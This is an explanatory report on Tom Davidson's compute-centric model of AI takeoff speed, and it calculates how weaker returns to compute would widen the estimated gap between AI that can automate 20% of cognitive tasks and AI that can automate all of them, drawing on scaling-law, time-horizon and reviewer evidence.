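# How weaker returns to compute would change the gap between partial and full AI automation

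## The gap between 20% and 100% automation, and the model that uses it

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human work to being able to do all of it. A long takeoff gives governments time to anticipate problems and safety researchers time to work on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. A short takeoff leaves less time for the technology to spread, which raises the chance that one company or state gets far ahead of everyone else.

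Writers have defined the start and end of this period differently. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Paul Christiano used economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he then worked. Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. His period starts earlier than Bostrom's and is defined by what AI can do, regardless of how much the economy uses it.

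Davidson's answer depends heavily on how much more "effective compute" it takes to train the AI at the end of this period than the AI at its start. He estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, shortened here to "the gap".

### What the percentages count

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, listening to the pipe and deciding what to do next, but not when turning the wrench.

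Tasks differ in importance, so Davidson weights each one by its economic value in 2020. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he calculates the weight by multiplying each worker's hours on the task by their hourly wage, adding up the results, and dividing by what all workers earned that year. A task that accounted for 1% of the world's labour income in 2020 therefore counts as 1%, whether a few well-paid people did it or many badly paid ones. Fixing the year matters because automation tends to make a task cheaper, which reduces its share of spending. If the weights changed with the economy, tasks would tend to count for less once they were automated. The choice of base year can still affect the results. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer pointed out that machine translation may already have lowered the measured value of translating, and proposed rerunning the analysis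 with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the results change.

Davidson concedes other weaknesses in the measure. The share of tasks that AI can perform is hard to observe, the economy keeps adding tasks that did not exist in 2020, and whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does related ones. No official statistic measures this share, so any claim that AI has reached 20% is a judgement.

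AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes that the task requires, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. AI can *readily automate* a task if there is also enough computing capacity to run all the copies needed to replace the people now doing it. If an AI could readily perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy, it could readily automate almost none of them. Similarly, if people write a billion emails a day, AI can readily automate email writing only if it can write more than a billion emails of similar quality a day.

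The gap is defined by the tasks AI can perform, whereas takeoff time is defined by the tasks it can automate, which also requires enough compute to run it at scale. In most of Davidson's simulations the difference comes to less than a year, since a world with enough compute to train such a system usually has enough to run a very large number of copies. Treating the two as equivalent fails when a system capable of full automation takes little compute to train, because there may then be too few chips to run the copies.

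The 20% starting point is a compromise, which Davidson calls "fairly arbitrary". He thought that one or two isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for all of the first 5%. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the measurement would miss much of the change it was supposed to capture. He notes that world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so a fifth of the work is worth around $10 trillion a year. AI could add that much value if firms used it wherever it was profitable, but regulation or caution could make the economic effects lag well behind the capabilities.

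### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As algorithms improve, developers can train the same system with fewer operations, so FLOP counts from different years aren't directly comparable. Effective compute adjusts for this by multiplying the physical compute used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. Davidson uses 2020.

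Suppose, as in his illustration, that one FLOP spent with 2025 algorithms is worth ten spent with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 10^25 physical FLOP in 2025 then counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. A developer using 2020 algorithms would have needed 10^26 physical FLOP to train an equally capable system.

Quantities that grow this fast are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100. When factors multiply, their OOMs add. If a developer uses 100 times as many operations and algorithms become 100 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 10,000, which is 2 + 2 = 4 OOMs.

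In this notation the gap is

gap = log10 (effective compute to train 100% AI ÷ effective compute to train 20% AI),

where "100% AI" can readily perform all cognitive tasks and "20% AI" a fifth of them by value. Davidson's best guess places 20% AI at 10^32 effective FLOP and 100% AI at 10^36, which gives 4 OOMs. The larger number, the full-automation requirement, is what he calls the training requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The gap alone does not fix it. A world in which the two thresholds stood at 10^28 and 10^32 would have the same gap and would reach both of them much sooner.

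Davidson is uncertain about the figure of 4 OOMs. He considers anything from about 1 OOM to about 8 plausible, so full automation might take anywhere from ten times to a hundred million times the effective compute of 20% automation. By his own account, evidence from machine learning and from the sizes of human and animal brains only weakly informs the estimate.

### Distance divided by speed

The gap is a distance. To turn it into years one needs the speed at which developers cross it, and Davidson's method is, to a first approximation, a schoolbook formula: takeoff time is the distance divided by the average speed. Speed here means the growth of effective compute in the largest training run in the world, which he splits into three factors:

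effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

"Software" is the efficiency of the algorithms, FLOP per dollar reflects the quality and price of the chips, and the last term is how much the developer is willing to pay. Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add.

*Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with invented numbers, in which spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year. Because these rates are continuously compounded, effective compute roughly triples each year, a gain of a little under half an OOM. At that pace, crossing 6 OOMs takes about 13 years.

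Davidson expects progress to speed up as the gap is being crossed, because investment will surge once the economic promise of AI is plain and AI will do a growing share of the work in AI research, chip research and the wider economy. He built a simulation of these effects, the Full Takeoff Model, using standard tools from growth economics. Because nearly every input is uncertain, he ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random (a Monte Carlo analysis). The median takeoff time was 2.9 years.

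The 2.9-year figure is only precise enough to read as "about three years", since the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, gives a median of 3.6 years. The figure comes from random draws with a median gap of 3.3 OOMs, so it isn't the takeoff time for a gap of 4 OOMs. A single simulation at Davidson's best-guess inputs, with the gap set at 4 OOMs, took about five years. That run is the better starting point for estimating how a different gap would change takeoff, because its gap is known.

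### The assumption that makes compute the ruler

All of this rests on Davidson's assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to train AI capable of every cognitive task using the ideas and algorithms of 2020. He assumes that experts in 2020 would have succeeded if given that compute and some two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. On this view, later advances in software reduce the compute required but are never strictly necessary.

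Without the assumption, the gap is undefined, because the ratio compares two quantities of compute under the same 2020 algorithms, and both have to exist. Davidson acknowledges that his framework therefore excludes the possibility of a new paradigm succeeding where the old one would have failed at any scale. It also leaves out training data and training environments (the simulated settings in which AI systems practise tasks), and it assumes capability rises continuously as inputs rise.

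The formula also assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale, because it multiplies software by physical compute. The reviewer doubted this, citing a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that compared an older neural network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened with scale. On the reviewer's reading of the results, at a thousand times the compute where the two designs perform equally, an LSTM needs about 3.5 times as much compute to match a transformer. At a million times, it needs about 12 times as much. (These two figures are calculated here from the reviewer's formula.) If the effect were extrapolated from training runs of 10^24 FLOP to 10^36, the simple formula would understate the gain from this one change of design by a factor of about 150.

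The factor of 150 deserves little trust, because it is extrapolated from a single change of architecture far beyond the range anyone has measured. The idea that an algorithm's value depends on scale is harder to dismiss. If it is right, a statement such as "one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten in 2020" holds only for training runs of a certain size, and an order of magnitude of effective compute from software is not quite interchangeable with one from chips. The same reviewer doubted that any efficiency factor could express a technique like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because the technique changes the kind of thing the model is doing.

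### When each tenfold increase buys less

Davidson made his estimate with an impression of how much each extra order of magnitude (OOM) of compute had improved language models in the preceding years. *Returns to compute* are the capability gained from each tenfold increase in training compute with algorithms held fixed, and *flatter scaling* is a fall in those returns. If scaling is now flatter than it was then, does the gap grow, does takeoff take longer, or is compute no longer the right unit?

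Suppose returns to compute fell to two thirds of their former level, evenly across the whole range between 20% AI and 100% AI. The tasks would not change, so the same improvement in capability would still separate the two systems. That improvement used to take four tenfold increases in compute. Each increase would now deliver two thirds as much, so it would take 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6. The gap would grow from 4 OOMs to 6, and the compute ratio from 10,000 to a million. This example does not come from Davidson.

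In this example the gap widens from 4 OOMs to 6, and the two extra OOMs mean a hundred times as much effective compute. Takeoff would lengthen in proportion only if effective compute grew at a constant rate. At half an OOM a year, 4 OOMs take eight years and 6 take twelve. But the growth rate depends on how much money is invested in AI and how much of the research AI is already doing. Both change during takeoff, so a 50% wider gap need not make takeoff 50% longer.

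Flatter scaling is different from slower growth in compute, though the two are easy to confuse. If investors lost patience and the largest training runs stopped growing so quickly, takeoff would take longer, but the gap would stay at 4 OOMs, because lower spending slows the growth of compute without changing how much more is needed for full automation. News about data-centre budgets is therefore not evidence about the width of the gap, and disappointing results from a very large training run are not direct evidence about how soon the next one will arrive.

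If returns fall to two thirds, the gap can still be measured in OOMs of training compute. Six OOMs is large but finite, and the assumption about 2020 algorithms still holds. If returns fell towards zero somewhere short of full automation, no amount of compute would achieve full automation with those algorithms, and the gap would have no finite value. Forecasters would have more trouble with a less extreme case, in which capability keeps rising at the old pace but the gains come increasingly from better data, new training environments, or letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem. A gap of 6 OOMs in training compute could then be correct and still be a poor guide to how many years remain.

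## How the estimate of four orders of magnitude was made

When Davidson made his estimate, nobody had trained an AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, or one that could perform all of them, so he could not measure the gap by comparing two training runs. He relied instead on indirect arguments, most of which give a width for the gap or a limit on it, and 4 OOMs is his judgement after weighing them against each other. *Takeoff speeds report* explains the reasoning behind each argument and gives the argument a weight from 1 to 5.

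Weaker returns to compute would raise the figures only for the arguments based on how much language models improved as developers trained them with more compute. The other arguments are based on brain sizes or the compute needed for particular kinds of training, so their figures would stay the same.

### Limits from the two ends

If existing systems fall short of 20% AI, the gap must be narrower than the distance from those systems to full automation. To estimate the compute needed for full automation, Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate the training compute for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her median was about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He raised this by one OOM, to 10^36 FLOP, because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build. The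 largest publicly known training run in July 2022, which he took to be Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two differ by about 11.5 OOMs, which *Takeoff speeds report* rounds to 12.

The shortcomings of AI systems in 2022 and 2023 lower this upper limit. Davidson thought that a system trained with about 10^27 FLOP, 300 times as much compute as the largest of those systems, would still fall short of 20% AI. The gap is therefore at most 9 OOMs.

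He also tried a rough economic extrapolation. Suppose the systems of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year to the world economy, which corresponds to about 1% of cognitive tasks. Market estimates suggested that the value added by AI was doubling every two years or so, while the largest training run grew by about one OOM. Getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, so 20% AI would need more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and the gap could be at most about 7.5 OOMs. He admits that he doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are. (His shorter summary attaches the figure of 7.5 to the comparison with PaLM, where the arithmetic gives 11.5.)

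If flatter scaling raises the compute required for full automation, these ceilings rise by the same number of OOMs. If it also raises the requirement for 20% AI, they come back down. Neither change matters much at Davidson's best guess, because a ceiling of 7.5 or 9 OOMs is well above 4. The ceilings matter more if full automation requires fairly little compute. If it takes only 10^30 FLOP and 10^27 FLOP is not enough for 20% AI, the gap cannot exceed 3 OOMs. *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best guess of 2 to 3 OOMs in that case, and of 5 to 6 OOMs if full automation takes 10^38 FLOP or more.

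The same limit explains why the median gap in Davidson's simulations was only 3.3 OOMs. With a wide gap and a low requirement for full automation, AI could already do much of the world's work. The simulation therefore redrew its inputs whenever they implied that existing AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which removed many of the wider gaps.

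### What language models gained from compute

OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute, and *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that its algorithms were about three times as efficient, so effective compute rose by a factor of about 300, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson's impression was that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2. He guessed that once AI could readily perform 20% of language-based tasks, two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs of effective compute, would enable it to perform all of them.

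The factor of 300 comes from data about the training runs, but the number of steps comes from intuition. Davidson calls it his "extremely rough sense", and he worries that people are bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. If he guessed one step too few, correcting the error would raise the estimate as much as returns to compute falling to two thirds. Three steps at the original returns would take 7.5 OOMs, and so would two steps at the weaker returns, because each would take 3.75 OOMs.

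Davidson had already revised this argument once, to account for stronger returns to compute. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. With a better balance between size and data, an improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take less compute. Davidson therefore cut his figure from 5 OOMs to 4, adding that better techniques might increase the returns to scaling further. By the same reasoning, weaker returns would widen the gap.

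He made a similar calculation for the board game Go, where Elo ratings put human and machine players on one scale. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute added roughly 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo, so crossing the human range takes four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. If the range starts just below professional strength, where people begin to earn money from the game, the estimate falls to between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

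Go is only one game, and language covers most cognitive tasks but not all of them. To allow for the tasks they leave out, Davidson settled on about five orders of magnitude from all the single-domain evidence. The expert commenting in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought this was the wrong kind of evidence. AI has gone from below the weakest humans to above the strongest in several domains while barely starting on others. The gap concerns the distance between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks, which the speed of improvement at one task doesn't reveal.

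A comparison across tasks comes closer to what the gap means. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks, which are standard tests of particular skills. When he extended the trends as straight lines, the first benchmark passed 90% about 4 OOMs of compute before the last one. With S-shaped curves the spread was about 5 OOMs. Davidson made three adjustments:

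- He left out a text-completion test because it was nearly identical to the task on which OpenAI had trained the models, which brought the spread to about 4 OOMs.
- He subtracted one OOM for the Chinchilla result, leaving 3.
- He added 2 OOMs because people who assemble benchmarks choose tests that suit current models, which makes the tests more alike in difficulty than the tasks people do for a living.

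The result is again about 5 OOMs. Both extrapolations leave out the benchmark where models did worst, so the true spread may be wider. Flatter scaling would widen the spread. If every score rose only two thirds as much per OOM, tests that had been 4 OOMs apart would be 6 OOMs apart.

Some abilities also take more compute to train, regardless of the returns to compute. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, has about as many adjustable parameters as GPT-1 (139 million and 117 million, respectively). Training AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^19 for GPT-1, a difference of roughly 4 OOMs. AlphaStar learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards for good results. If some valuable tasks need that kind of training and others don't, that alone could make the gap wider than 4 OOMs.

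The reviewer wanted to give this cross-domain evidence much more weight, and pointed out that the two differences can add up. Suppose the hardest language task takes 4 OOMs more compute than the easiest, and tasks that need reinforcement learning vary just as much but all take another 4 OOMs. Then more than 8 OOMs separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement learning task. That matters only if people are paid to do both. Flatter scaling in language models would widen the range among language tasks but would not change the historical difference in compute between AlphaStar and GPT-1.

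### Brains, slow feedback and half-automated jobs

Davidson inferred from research on brain volume and intelligence that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that a 10% larger AI model would gain as much. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Davidson's intuition is that an AI at the lower level could do less than a fifth of economic tasks, and one at the higher level could do nearly all of them. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so training takes 100 times the compute and the gap is 2 OOMs.

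Small changes to this argument narrow the gap further. People with larger brains don't have more years to learn, so a brain ten times the size would use only about ten times as much computation over a lifetime of learning, which would make the gap 1 OOM. The reviewer also saw no evidence that members of the same species with larger brains learn from more data, and thought the estimate should be halved. If the relevant range runs from an IQ of 70 to 125, the estimate halves again, to 0.5 OOMs.

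Comparisons between species give a wider spread. A human brain has about three times the processing capacity of a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If the difference between chimpanzees and humans is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs wide. He also considers rats, whose brains are about 100 times smaller than ours. If rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks after being bred for the purpose, the gap would be 4 to 6 OOMs, but he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. His best guesses are about 3 OOMs from the animal comparisons and 2 to 3 from human IQ.

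He chose figures above most of these calculations because AI is much better at some tasks than others. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI may therefore start doing valuable work while it is still very bad at most tasks, and 20% AI may come earlier than a comparison with brains implies. The reviewer made a related point that chimpanzee brains are organised much like ours, so an enlarged one would probably overtake people at nearly everything at about the same time. AI is organised differently, so there is no reason to expect it to follow that pattern.

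The figures on IQ and brain size matter here if we assume that AI models gain from size as brains do. Flatter scaling in AI weakens that assumption, so a forecaster who accepts that returns have fallen has a reason to give the figures less weight, though the figures themselves stay the same.

The argument from *horizon length* also comes from Cotra's report. Horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, whereas one that learns to run a business might have to work for months before anyone knows whether a decision was good. If a one-second horizon is enough to automate the first tasks and full automation needs a one-year horizon, or about 30 million seconds, with a model at least as large, training takes at least 30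 million times as much compute, or about 7.5 OOMs. Davidson expected the horizons to differ by less. A range from ten seconds to a month gives a little over 5 OOMs, and he tentatively concluded that the gap was wider than 5.

Returns to compute don't enter this calculation, because the extra orders of magnitude come from how much compute each lesson takes. Adding weaker returns to this estimate could still count the same difficulty twice. If language models are improving more slowly because the remaining tasks need slow feedback, the horizon argument already includes part of that slowdown.

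The last argument suggests a narrower gap but doesn't quantify how much narrower. *Takeoff speeds report* gives a toy example in which the economy consists of 100 basic tasks and each larger piece of work, such as preparing a presentation, uses 90 of them. Fitting an AI into the middle of someone's work is awkward, so the example assumes it is worthwhile only when the AI can do at least 80 of the 90. AI then does almost no paid work until it can do most basic tasks, and complete automation follows soon afterwards. Davidson's one-year limit on workflow changes strengthens the effect.

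The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap was the right way to represent this obstacle. Slow adoption of early systems and a narrow gap both shorten the measured takeoff, but progress during the takeoff may look completely different in the two cases. The argument has no figure attached, so there is no number to multiply when returns fall.

### Revising only the arguments that depend on returns

The table gives Davidson's reading of each argument, the weight he gives it, and the result if returns to compute fall to two thirds of their former level. The last column and the averages are this report's own calculations.

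| Argument | Original reading (OOMs) | Weight | If returns fall to two thirds (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement | at most 12 | 5 | ceiling rises if the requirement rises |
| Limits of existing systems | at most 9 | 3 | depends on which end moves |
| Differences between domains | about 5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Improvement within a domain | about 5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 | more than 5 |
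| Animal brains | about 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Human brains and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | narrower | 4 | narrower |
| **Weighted average of the five rows with a central figure** | **4.2** | | **5.4** |

The averages count "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. They only approximate Davidson's procedure, because he adjusted the table before calculating a weighted average and treated the result as one influence on his judgement. The calculation multiplies both language-model rows by 1.5, including the OOMs he added by hand for the variety of real work. If the two OOMs he added to the benchmark spread stay fixed, the row for differences between domains becomes 6.5 and the revised average is 5.1.

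Both averages are below the running example's 6 orders of magnitude, which assumes a true gap of 4. Davidson chose 4 as a compromise between evidence from AI, which suggested about 5, and evidence from brains, which suggested 2 or 3. New evidence about AI scaling changes only the AI estimate, so the average rises by less than 50%.

The better answer depends on whether the brain evidence should keep its weight. If a forecaster discards it because AI no longer seems to scale as brains do, the revised average becomes 6.9 OOMs. Part of that increase comes from discarding the low figures, since the original average without them is already 5. Someone who starts from Davidson's table could therefore reasonably arrive at about 5 to 7 OOMs. The running example's 6 is within that range, but the evidence doesn't favor it over the other values.

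Another check is to compare the result with Davidson's own guess. If 20% AI still takes 10^32 FLOP and the gap widens to 6 OOMs, full automation takes 10^38 FLOP. Davidson guessed a gap of 5 to 6 OOMs for a requirement that high. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because both numbers rest on the same person's judgement.

The original figure of 4 OOMs is a rough estimate. Its inputs include guesses about how many improvements like GPT-3 remain and which jobs someone with an IQ of 45 could do, as well as weights that another careful person would have set differently. Multiplying it by 1.5 keeps all of these uncertainties and doesn't make the figure more accurate. Davidson's plausible range of 1 to 8 OOMs is much wider than the difference between 4 and 6.

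### Other people's widths

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objects to averaging the figures because several of them are lower bounds. The IQ comparison ignores that tasks also differ in how hard they are for machines relative to people, so the real gap should be at least as wide as that comparison implies. If one argument shows that a gap is at least 2 orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least 5, the sensible conclusion is at least 5, but an average gives 3.5. The reviewer recommends taking roughly the larger bound and thinks Davidson may have made the gap too narrow. With this approach, the brain evidence no longer lowers the estimate, and a fall in returns has almost its full effect on the gap.

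The reviewer still thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be faster than Davidson expected, because a new prompting method or network design might lead to full automation within a few years.

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a public critique, questions whether compute is the right unit. It argues that 2020-type systems rely on correlations in their training data and cannot reliably handle situations unlike that data, however much compute developers use. Automating many safety-critical jobs would then require new ideas. If so, Davidson's assumption about 2020 algorithms fails, and a wider estimate in orders of magnitude would not fix this.

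Davidson's own figure also varies a little. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he puts the median at 3 to 4 OOMs and uses 3.5 for the calculation, with 1 and 8 as the extremes. The slides' arguments for 1 to 2 OOMs are the effect of brain size on intelligence and the difficulty of automating a fifth of a job. Their arguments for 4 to 8 are the variety of work in the economy, AI's uneven abilities and the high cost of training some types of AI. Opinions about how close full automation is can support either range.

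Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had in mind a much lower requirement for full automation, about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. He suggested combining it with a gap of 2 OOMs, because the gap is probably narrower if full automation takes less compute. This fits Davidson's guess of 2 to 3 OOMs for a requirement of 10^30 FLOP. A narrower initial gap also means a smaller revision. If returns fall evenly to two thirds of their previous level, an initial estimate of 2 OOMs should rise to 3, an increase of one OOM, compared with two in the running example.

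## Turning weaker returns to compute into a wider gap

People who say that AI scaling has slowed may mean any of three things. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who discussed his essays on the subject in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, separates them:

- The *scaling law* relates a model's size, data or training compute to its prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text in material resembling its training data.
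- *Growth in training compute* is the factor by which developers increase the compute behind a leading model each year.
- The *value of scaling* is the practical benefit of each tenfold increase in that compute.

The gap widens only if scaling becomes less valuable. Ord thinks the growth of training compute has slowed from roughly tenfold to roughly threefold a year, but this slowdown affects only how fast developers cross the gap.

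The scaling law is easy to confuse with the value of scaling, because both describe what more compute achieves. Ord thinks the law may well be holding while the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute has dropped. Whether that value has dropped is an empirical question, but calculating how much a drop would widen the gap between partial and full automation is mostly arithmetic.

### The basic conversion

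Let D be the difference in capability between 20% AI and 100% AI, and let s be the capability gained from each OOM of compute. Then

gap = D ÷ s.

If returns fall to a fraction r of their former level, the gap becomes D ÷ (r × s), which is the old gap divided by r. A forecaster who accepts Davidson's 4 OOMs for the old gap therefore needs to estimate only r. The gap grows to 6 OOMs if returns fall to two thirds of their former level, 8 at half, and 12 at one third. Davidson considers 8 the top of the plausible range. The drop from full returns to two thirds adds 2 OOMs, and the drop from two thirds to one third adds 6, so an error in r matters more when r is smaller.

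The formula requires a scale on which each OOM used to bring the same gain, and values of s that both come from the same kind of measurement. Many apparent falls in returns do not meet the second requirement. The table applies the formula to three measures of capability. The distances are assumptions, chosen for illustration or worked backwards from Davidson's 4 OOMs, so they are not independent evidence for his figure.

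| Measure | Assumed distance D | Gain per OOM, before and after | Gap in OOMs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, illustrative exponent | 0.2 (log10 of the ratio of losses) | 0.05, then 0.033 | 4, then 6 |
| Loss, exponent fitted above a floor | 0.62 (log10 of the ratio of losses) | 0.155, then 0.103 | 4, then 6 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour to 167 hours | 5 times, then 3 times | 3.2, then 4.7 |
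| Human standard deviations | 4.8 | 1.2, then 0.8 | 4, then 6 |

### Prediction loss

No model can predict text perfectly, because a sentence can continue in more than one way. Loss therefore has a floor, and more compute can remove only the excess above it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the relationship as

loss − floor = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α). If 20% AI and 100% AI each correspond to some level of excess loss, then

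gap = (1/α) × log10 (excess loss of 20% AI ÷ excess loss of 100% AI).

Suppose the excess loss has to fall by 37%, so the logarithm is 0.2. The gap is then 4 OOMs if α is 0.05 and 6 OOMs if α is 0.033.

The exponent of 0.05 in the early literature comes from a different formula, one with no floor on the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as compute to the power 0.050. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly every study that leaves out the floor gets about the same number. Exponents for the excess loss alone are larger. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give 0.155 or 0.178 for DeepMind's Chinchilla study, depending on which of two published fits is used. At 0.155, a gap of 4 OOMs means the excess loss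 has to fall by a factor of 10^0.62, to about a quarter of its starting value. If the exponent then drops to 0.103, the gap is again 6 OOMs.

Either exponent works if the distance comes from the same kind of fit. Mixing fits makes the gap far too large or far too small. For example, dividing a logarithm of 0.62 by an exponent of 0.05 gives a gap of more than 12 OOMs, while dividing 0.2 by 0.155 gives 1.3.

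The same mistake can make steady returns appear to have fallen sharply. Pearce and Song generated artificial training results from a Chinchilla curve with an exponent of 0.178. When they analysed those results as Kaplan and colleagues had done, using small models, leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and fitting no floor, they got an exponent of 0.069. Someone who took 0.178 for the old returns and 0.069 for the new would conclude that the gap had widened from 4 OOMs to more than 10, even though both exponents come from the same curve.

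A fit without a floor also flattens as models improve, even if the underlying law never changes. On the same Chinchilla curve, where the floor is 1.817, the slope of total loss is about 0.054 when the loss is 2.6. After about 3.5 more OOMs of compute, the loss is 2.0 and the slope is 0.016. The exponent of the excess loss is 0.178 throughout, so this flattening should not widen the gap.

Including the floor is difficult in practice because researchers have to estimate it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines six models from the Pythia family and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. It also finds that fitting a line to the excess loss requires an extremely accurate value for the floor. If the excess is 0.4 at 20% AI and 0.1 at 100% AI, and α is 0.155, the gap is 3.9 OOMs. The gap falls to 3.1 OOMs if the true floor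 is 0.05 lower and rises to 5.5 if the floor is 0.05 higher. A small error in the floor can therefore change the gap about as much as returns falling to two thirds of their original value.

### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, an evaluation organisation, has tracked time horizons for software tasks. They are closer to paid work than loss is, and they have grown by roughly constant factors, so they suit the formula if expressed as logarithms.

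Suppose 20% AI has a horizon of one hour and 100% AI has a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, though nobody has established that these horizons match these shares of the economy. The horizon then has to grow 167-fold, and the base-10 logarithm of 167 is 2.22. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 5, whose logarithm is 0.70, the gap is 2.22 ÷ 0.70 = 3.2 OOMs. If each tenfold increase multiplies it by 3, the gap is 4.7 OOMs. Although 3 is 60% of 5, returns fall to 68% of their earlier value because the formula measures them by the logarithm of the multiplier.

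The choice of endpoint matters too. If one counts a month as 730 calendar hours, the two gaps become 4.1 and 6.0 OOMs.

The factor of 5 comes from a forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, whose author plotted METR's horizons against estimates of training compute. The fit was loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation, and a fit to only four GPT models gave a factor of 3.2. Newer models also tend to have better algorithms, and the author acknowledges that the data could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The post therefore overstates returns to compute as defined here, with algorithms held fixed.

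Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closer to that definition. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. For most of the comparisons, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores. The horizon grew as compute to the power 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about 2.8. At that rate, going from one hour to 167 hours takes 4.9 OOMs of compute.

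Most of the difference between this result and the forum post's could come from removing algorithmic progress from the calculation. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that returns have fallen to 65% of their earlier level, even though that is almost exactly the two thirds used in the running example. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate is the better starting value for s, though it rests on only two families of models.

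### Human standard deviations

AI progress can also be measured against the spread of human ability. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that each OOM of effective compute raises an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. One standard deviation above the median is the 84th percentile, and five is slightly better than the best person in a profession of 2 million.

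At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, Davidson's 4 OOMs correspond to 4.8 standard deviations, which is nearly the distance from the median professional to the best. If returns fell to 0.8 standard deviations per OOM, covering those 4.8 standard deviations would take 6 OOMs.

Greenblatt attaches "huge error bars" to his guess, and his evidence explains why:

- **Exams.** GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by amounts ranging from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. The average over the five exams he lists is 1.2. He thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which implies about 0.8 to 1.2 per OOM.
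- **Reasoning models.** OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation above the model before on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. For the earlier step, a factor of ten is Greenblatt's guess.
- **Brain size.** The correlation between brain volume and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM.
- **Go.** The progress of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero during training suggests 2 to 4, although he notes that comparing points within one training run can exaggerate the speed of improvement.

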